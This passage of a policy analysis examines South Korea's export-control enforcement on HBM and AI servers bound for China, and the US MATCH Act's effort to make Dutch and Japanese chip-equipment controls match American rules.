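|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (TPP 15,832) | Needed | Needed |
| Nvidia A100 (TPP 4,992) | Needed | Apparently not needed |
| Loose HBM3E stack | Needed | Apparently not needed |
| HBM3E packaged with a weak processor | Depends on the package's dominant function | Apparently not needed |

Korean customs could act if an exporter lied about the goods, but an exporter who declares a working processor as a processor may be telling the truth. In September the ministry added a rule requiring exporters to verify the buyer, the end user and the intended use, but it does not help much because it covers only listed goods and those that need a catch-all licence. If SK Hynix sells memory to a chip-design firm inside Korea, that sale is not an export.

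Korea could close most of this gap by adding HBM to its export control list, using the American density limit and covering packages designed to be taken apart. Law-abiding manufacturers would have to apply to both the Korean and American governments for the same sale, and China might retaliate against Korean plants on its territory. But Korean officers could then seize a shipment under Korean law without having to interpret an American technical note.

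### What customs found

The Korea Customs Service announced on 6 July 2026 that it had uncovered trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May, more than in all of 2025. The Korea Times gives the total as $503 million (*Customs agency uncovers $503 mil. worth of trade security violations*, 2026). The Information's figure of $560 million seems to be the same total at a different exchange rate.

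Most of the trade security violations, by value, were unrelated to diversion to China. Foreign goods relabelled as Korean accounted for 527.3 billion won, and one company had put Korean labels on 230,000 pieces of chipmaking equipment bound for the United States. The other 243 billion won, or 32% of the total, came from 11 cases of strategic goods exported without a licence or under a false declaration, according to *Trade security violations hit record high* (이, 2026).

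The service did not say what share concerned chips. It described a company that had exported 816 AI servers, worth 250 billion won, without licences. That is slightly more than the total for the strategic category, so the server case may make up nearly all of the category, with rounding explaining the difference, or the service may have counted it elsewhere. A case involving battery-making equipment also seems to belong in the category, because the companies had allegedly hidden a destination that required a licence, but it was worth 476.8 billion won, almost twice the category's total. None of the cases the service described involved HBM.

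The 816 servers were worth about $163 million at the exchange rate The Korea Times used, or $200,000 each, close to the price of a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The total is about 12 times what C4ADS found in trade records from Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The service did not name the servers' destination, but the size of the case suggests that Korea may be a significant route for servers as well as memory.

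Later figures look more alarming. 정 (2026), in *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급*, reports that illegal exports of strategic goods reached 819.9 billion won by the end of August, 134 times the amount for all of 2022. A few very large cases explain much of that increase. The number of cases tells a calmer story:

| Year | Value (billion won) | Cases customs sent to prosecutors | Cases counted by the trade ministry |
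|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.1 | 14 | 34 |
| 2023 | 30.7 | 13 | 69 |
| 2024 | 191.4 | 53 | 68 |
| 2025 | 198.3 | 34 | 33 |
| 2026, to August | 819.9 | 22 | 47 |

The ministry's count is usually higher because it includes cases that ended in administrative penalties. Neither series measures undetected smuggling, and some of the increase since 2023 may reflect more investigation. The customs service set up a trade-security task force in February 2025, added units at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices that December, and created a permanent division for the work in February 2026.

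The investigators still have little technical help. KOSTI has posted only three people to the customs service to identify strategic goods, one each at Incheon airport, in Busan and at headquarters. They can advise on shipments that already look suspicious, but they could hardly examine a meaningful share of the country's chip exports.

Foreign tips partly make up for this. The customs service works with Korea's intelligence agency and two American agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Segye Ilbo's *2026년 ‘무역안보 침해 범죄’ 적발 역대 최대* (2026) reports that the service caught the server exporter through international cooperation, but does not name the partner. Korea therefore helps stop restricted servers when its own law covers them.

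In South Korea, breaking a licence condition can bring five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods, compared with a US maximum of twice the value. The ministry can also restrict a company's exports of strategic items for up to three years. But Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) found that Korean courts often impose fines or suspended sentences, even in large cases. One company's staff made 76 shipments of banned machine tools to Russia over 16 months.

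### No public action on HBM

By 5 December 2026 there was no public sign of a Korean investigation, prosecution or rule change in response to the HBM reports of early November. The revised list had been in preparation since July, before those reports. Tom's Hardware predicted on 3 November that Seoul would act later, and one of the smugglers told The Information that he expected Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement.

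Five weeks is a short time for a criminal inquiry, and investigators may be working quietly. They would first have to find an offence under Korean law. A false customs declaration is the most promising charge, especially if the processor doesn't work. Korean investigators could also pass evidence to BIS, which could pursue the exporter for breaking American rules.

For now Samsung and SK Hynix have more reason than the Korean government to look for decoys, because their products are in the packages and BIS could investigate them as it investigated TSMC. When The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* reported on the risk in November, Washington had not announced new compliance duties for the two companies. According to the article, stricter American checks would probably require them to verify end users, intended uses and possible re-exports. A memory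 maker can ask a small chip designer how many processors it has sold and to whom. It doesn't need a new Korean law to refuse an order for thousands of HBM stacks for an unknown processor.

### Samsung's foundry and the packagers

The November BIS rule puts other Korean companies in a similar position. Six of the 24 packaging and testing companies that BIS had approved worldwide are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Until November, any of them could clear an advanced logic chip for shipment by attesting to its transistor count.

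BIS no longer accepts these attestations for designers from China, Southeast Asia's main chip hubs and some other countries. Small designers without BIS approval had been the main users of this fast track (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). A start-up in Singapore that wants Samsung to make its chip must now get approval from BIS, or Samsung must apply for a licence to ship the chip. Either could take months, and the start-up might move its order elsewhere, though a Taiwanese foundry would face the same rule.

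The new rule also gives Samsung some protection, because it makes Samsung less likely to manufacture chips for a front company in Southeast Asia and so repeat the mistake TSMC made with Sophgo.

The rule is less strict for designers in Korea itself, who can still rely on the attestations. The firm in The Information's story could also rely on them if it is based there. These checks involve the foundry, the packager and BIS, but no Korean officials.

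### Do the licences make Korea cooperate?

Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China need new American licences for 2027, and both companies would suffer if Washington withheld them. The timing only partly supports the idea that Korea enforces export controls for this reason. Korea tightened its chip and equipment lists in September 2026, after the plants had lost their permanent permissions and while the next licences were pending. But the customs service set up its task force six months before Washington announced that it would revoke those permissions, and both law firms describe the new list as an update to match international control regimes.

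Tariffs probably explain more of the customs crackdown than export controls do. Relabelled goods made up about two-thirds of the violations in early 2026, and sellers often relabel Chinese products as Korean to avoid high American tariffs. Korea has an interest in stopping this before the United States starts to distrust goods labelled Korean.

Fear of losing the licences has also not led Korea to adopt the rules Washington would presumably value most. Korea has not added HBM to its control list or lowered its chip limit to 4,800. It showed that it can act quickly against one country when it greatly expanded its catch-all controls on ordinary goods for Russia, but it has done nothing similar for China. There is no public evidence that BIS has made the plants' licences conditional on Korean enforcement. BIS's dispute with SK Hynix was about adding capacity in Dalian.

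The licences put more direct pressure on the companies. Samsung and SK Hynix deal with BIS every year over equipment licences, and they use American tools in their Korean factories. A serious violation could endanger both the licences and their access to those tools. The companies therefore have strong reasons to follow American rules whatever Korean law says, which makes it easier for Seoul to leave its own law unchanged.

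### Korea's bargaining power

The Korean argument is that Washington would hurt itself by pushing too hard. American AI companies need Korean memory, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix makes memory wafers on a large scale in the United States. In July 2026 Washington imposed a 12.5% tariff on Korean goods over forced labour but exempted DRAM, flash memory and HBM, according to 김's *12.5% 강제노동 관세 피한 반도체…다음 관문은 美 과잉생산 조사*. A tariff on HBM would have raised costs for American data centres. Korean industry representatives told Asia Business Daily in January that memory and packaging could become even more strategically valuable as AI chips grew more expensive.

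Lee notes that Beijing is exploiting Seoul's unease, with Chinese state media urging Korean companies to resist American pressure. Korea has little room to do that. It could hardly threaten to withhold HBM, because SK Hynix sells most of its supply to Nvidia and would hurt itself first. American dependence on Korean memory has helped keep existing trade flowing, but it did not persuade Commerce to approve SK Hynix's expansion in Dalian, even with a $45 billion plant in New York on offer. In 2024 the Korean ministry reassured companies that their plants with validated end-user (VEU) status could keep receiving exports, but nine months later Washington announced that it would end that status.

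A new tariff dispute may test this bargaining power again. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative accused 14 economies of contributing to excess manufacturing capacity and proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods. The rate could rise to 25% if talks fail or Korea does not keep its commitments. The US report cites a planned chip cluster in south-western Korea as an example of state-backed overcapacity, according to The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026). The Korean ministry replied that companies invest because of demand. It wants to keep the 15% ceiling set in the two countries' trade deal.

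The proposal is formally separate from export controls, but Seoul has to deal with it while its companies await their 2027 licences. The earlier exemption for memory does not automatically apply, so Korean negotiators will have to argue for it again before a hearing on 25 January.

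## Can Washington make the Netherlands and Japan match its equipment rules?

Washington generally lets Dutch and Japanese toolmakers ship to China from their home countries without an American licence because it expects their governments to control the same machines. Many members of Congress think those governments have done too little. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give both governments a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

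Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and Senate in April 2026. By 5 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill but had not published the final text, so the House texts from April and June are the best guide to its details.

### Machines and plants

The bill would keep certain machines out of almost every plant in China, including those that make only older chips. It would also keep almost all equipment out of certain plants.

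The countrywide control covers "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that China cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. US officials would review the list every year, but the bill specifies equipment that it must include. As introduced on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) listed all immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light. These machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The bill also listed cobalt deposition tools, tools for HBM's vertical connections, and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers.

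The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, no longer names cryogenic etchers. This concession is smaller than it seems because BIS already restricts sales of these tools to advanced plants, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes, and officials could put them back on the list if Chinese versions were not good enough.

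The revised bill still covers immersion lithography machines, and appears to include every model, which is probably its largest practical effect. Officials would presume denial even for the older machines that the Netherlands still lets ASML sell to China, even if the buyer made only simple chips for cars.

The plant-based control covers Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, Chinese toolmakers' plants, and plants of SMIC, CXMT and the flash maker YMTC. The bill's supporters want to cover whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). CXMT has so far avoided the Entity List, but the bill would place similar restrictions on it. The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether these would cover all of CXMT's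 plants or only those that US rules already restrict.

The original bill also named Huawei and Hua Hong. Tom's Hardware reported in April that the revised bill still named all five companies, but the committee text covers only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law. A Huawei or Hua Hong plant would be covered only if it made advanced chips.

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text |
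|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for equipment | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered plants | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, no stated policy of denial |
| Chipmakers covered by name or reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Cryogenic etchers | Named | Not named |
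| Existing foreign-owned plants | Exempt | Exempt |

Servicing includes installation, repair, training and software updates, whether an engineer does the work in person or remotely.

### After the deadline

Under the committee text, officials have 90 days to list the equipment and plants, and talks with the allies begin at once. By day 240 officials must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has matched the controls or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, if an ally is taking concrete steps. The Commerce Department must then impose American controls on equipment from the countries that did not match them.

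Zhang, writing for The Epoch Times, reports that the Senate bill has the shorter deadline, 150 days with a possible 90-day extension. Press reports in early December still described a 150-day deadline for allies. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would be 30 May 2027 under the Senate bill and 28 August under the committee text. Full extensions would move the Senate deadline to 28 August and the committee deadline to 27 October.

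In practice, the bill would extend American jurisdiction to every modern chipmaking tool. The usual threshold is 25% controlled American content, but the bill would cover a machine with any such content, or with a chip designed or made using American technology.

ASML might still defy a legal claim that the Dutch government rejected, but doing without parts would be harder. The bill lets the Commerce Department restrict what foreign companies do with American components, and it lists deep-ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint. If Washington barred Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, from supplying lasers for machines bound for China, ASML would have to turn to Gigaphoton of Japan, so Washington has good reason to seek Japan's cooperation too. Washington could therefore probably stop most new sales without Dutch consent. It would have more trouble controlling repairs, because locally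 hired engineers do much of that work.

The administration could also choose to do less than Congress wants. Officials may accept foreign controls that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, and they could interpret that phrase generously. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered for the House defence bill in June, allows officials to keep the certification confidential. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce little beyond the minimum. It also describes the controls as nearly permanent once Congress passes them, but the House texts expire after five years.

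### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The House texts exempt any plant that exists when the bill becomes law if the company that owns and operates it has its headquarters and ultimate parent outside the countries of concern. Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC's in Nanjing seem to qualify. ASML could therefore still sell an immersion machine to SK Hynix in Wuxi that it could not sell to CXMT.

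The exemption covers only the bill's own controls. The Korean companies would still need their annual licences for American equipment, and the exemption would not help SK Hynix get American tools for the mostly empty Mod B at Dalian. Japanese and Dutch tools for Mod B would probably be exempt, since the building dates from 2023, but tools for a new plant would not be. A plant would also lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it, which would make it harder for the Korean owners to sell and leave.

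The original bill covered the plants of any company with a joint development or technology-transfer agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, and the exemption for foreign owners did not apply to this provision. The two companies' reported tests of etchers from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, might not have brought their plants under it, but a formal development agreement with AMEC could have. The committee text drops the provision. It is still meant to cut Chinese toolmakers off from American and allied parts, so AMEC could become a less reliable backup supplier.

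### The defence bill

*Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Sen. Banks, reported in July that senators would include the MATCH Act and two other chip measures in their version of the defence bill. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. Senator Tim Scott approved the whole package on 3 December.

According to Eastland, one notable change by negotiators is that companies such as ASML will need American permission to service restricted tools. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so. House members had made much the same change in April, so the final text seems to have moved from the Senate's position towards the House's.

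Congress expects to vote on the defence bill around mid-December, and the White House can still lobby for changes before then. The bill could also stall for unrelated reasons. Twelve senators want to remove its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

### Who loses the business?

Representative Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, says the bill will "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" (The Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*). When Washington stops Lam Research from supplying a Chinese plant and Tokyo Electron takes the order, the plant still gets its machine and Lam loses the revenue. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls the difference between U.S. and allied rules "the allied gap".

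The complaint is fair for some machines and for servicing, which American companies are not allowed to do at advanced Chinese plants. But American toolmakers still sell a lot in China. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had combined revenue of $19 billion there in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware. They presumably supplied much of the rest from factories in other countries.

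ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, which would be roughly €9 billion on total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to the investor article *ASML Aktie* (2026). If China's share were still a fifth, a loss of that size would be about half of ASML's Chinese business. The company does not expect to meet all its customers' demand in 2027 or 2028, so it might use some of the freed capacity to supply customers outside China, although they may want newer machines.

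### "Agreed, not imposed"

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). He had said in June that his government shared its partners' security concerns but preferred to judge each licence application individually rather than refuse whole countries. This policy difference would remain even if Washington softened its tone.

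Other Europeans have backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. He also said European controls had no leakage. But the American complaint is largely about sales that Dutch rules allow, so enforcing those rules better would not settle it. President Macron called for solidarity when a member state faces economic pressure, and France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available.

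The bill could also affect ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*.

Sjoerdsma has also criticised Washington for letting very advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies to sell less, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an earlier article from the same investor site. He has a point, since BIS has approved large sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. An American official could answer that a chip loses its value within a few years, while a lithography machine can produce new chips for decades. That is a reasonable argument for stricter rules on machines, but it is awkward to make to a Dutch minister whose country's largest company would lose sales under them. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, but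 apparently not sales of the H200.

On 4 December Sjoerdsma rejected the softer terms on servicing. Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* reports that the Dutch government still wants to stop the bill and, if it passes, will consider how to oppose its application. The terms would help ASML only if Washington granted it a licence, and accepting them would concede that Washington could decide who repairs Dutch machines.

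The Dutch cabinet has written to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position as leverage, but he ruled nothing out. Such a threat would be serious because American chipmakers cannot make advanced chips without ASML's machines, but it is hard to believe because carrying it out would also damage ASML.

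### Japan's difficulty with named companies

Japan has been quieter, although the bill would affect Nikon's immersion machines and Tokyo Electron's etchers. In April neither Japan nor the Netherlands would comment publicly on the bill, Tom's Hardware reported. Both had tightened their controls in 2023 and 2024 under American pressure, but neither had gone as far as the bill would require.

AI Frontiers found that Japan has limited legal power to block exports to particular companies, so part of the American request would be difficult to meet. Japan could probably meet the countrywide demand by refusing licences for listed machines to all Chinese-owned plants. The much broader plant-based control would require Japan to block exports of almost anything to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, including ordinary parts, and to require licences for repairs.

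That might take new legislation, which Japan could hardly pass and put into effect in 150 days. The Japanese government could therefore agree with Washington and still miss the deadline. It might not mind much, since Tokyo Electron would then be refusing Chinese orders because of American law rather than a Japanese decision.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to use an inferior Chinese machine when it can buy a reliable Dutch one, but if it loses that option, it has to help a local supplier improve.

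The record since the American controls of October 2022 gives this some support. Chinese toolmakers have nearly caught up in etching and deposition, where American companies lost access to advanced Chinese plants. According to ChinaTalk, though, the Chinese machines may work more slowly, and their makers would struggle to produce enough of them. China has made much less progress in lithography, where Chinese buyers could still get older Dutch machines. The best-known Chinese lithography machine, from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had no confirmed use in production by April 2026.

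But lithography is also much harder. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, so China's slow progress may have little to do with the supply of Dutch machines. And Chinese toolmakers did not need a complete ban to improve at etching, since Japanese rivals kept selling in China throughout. The pattern is consistent with Dassen's argument but does not show how much a ban would speed up Chinese companies' progress.

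Two provisions of the bill are meant to address the objection. One focuses the countrywide control on equipment that China cannot yet make well, and the other would deny Chinese toolmakers the foreign parts that go into their own machines. The second could slow the development of substitutes considerably, but it would be difficult to enforce because a power generator or a laser part is much easier to divert than a lithography machine.

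Because CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled ASML machines, a ban in 2027 might not limit their lithography capacity until around 2029. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could shift some of their spending from ASML to Chinese suppliers. Dassen is probably right that a ban would speed up the development of substitutes for older lithography machines. Washington would gain the most if it could restrict repairs and spare parts, because those limits would affect machines already in Chinese plants.

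### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry said in April that it would assess the bill's effect on Chinese interests and take any countermeasures it considered necessary. Zhang reports that Beijing had issued regulations that month that let it freeze the assets of foreign companies, fine them or restrict their trade if they help carry out foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. In July Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

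Sjoerdsma says he has seen no sign that China plans to retaliate against the Netherlands, because Beijing blames Washington for the bill. That could change if the Dutch adopted the controls themselves, which gives The Hague another reason to let the deadline pass. ASML would still risk US penalties if it repaired a machine at SMIC without a licence, and Chinese penalties if it refused.
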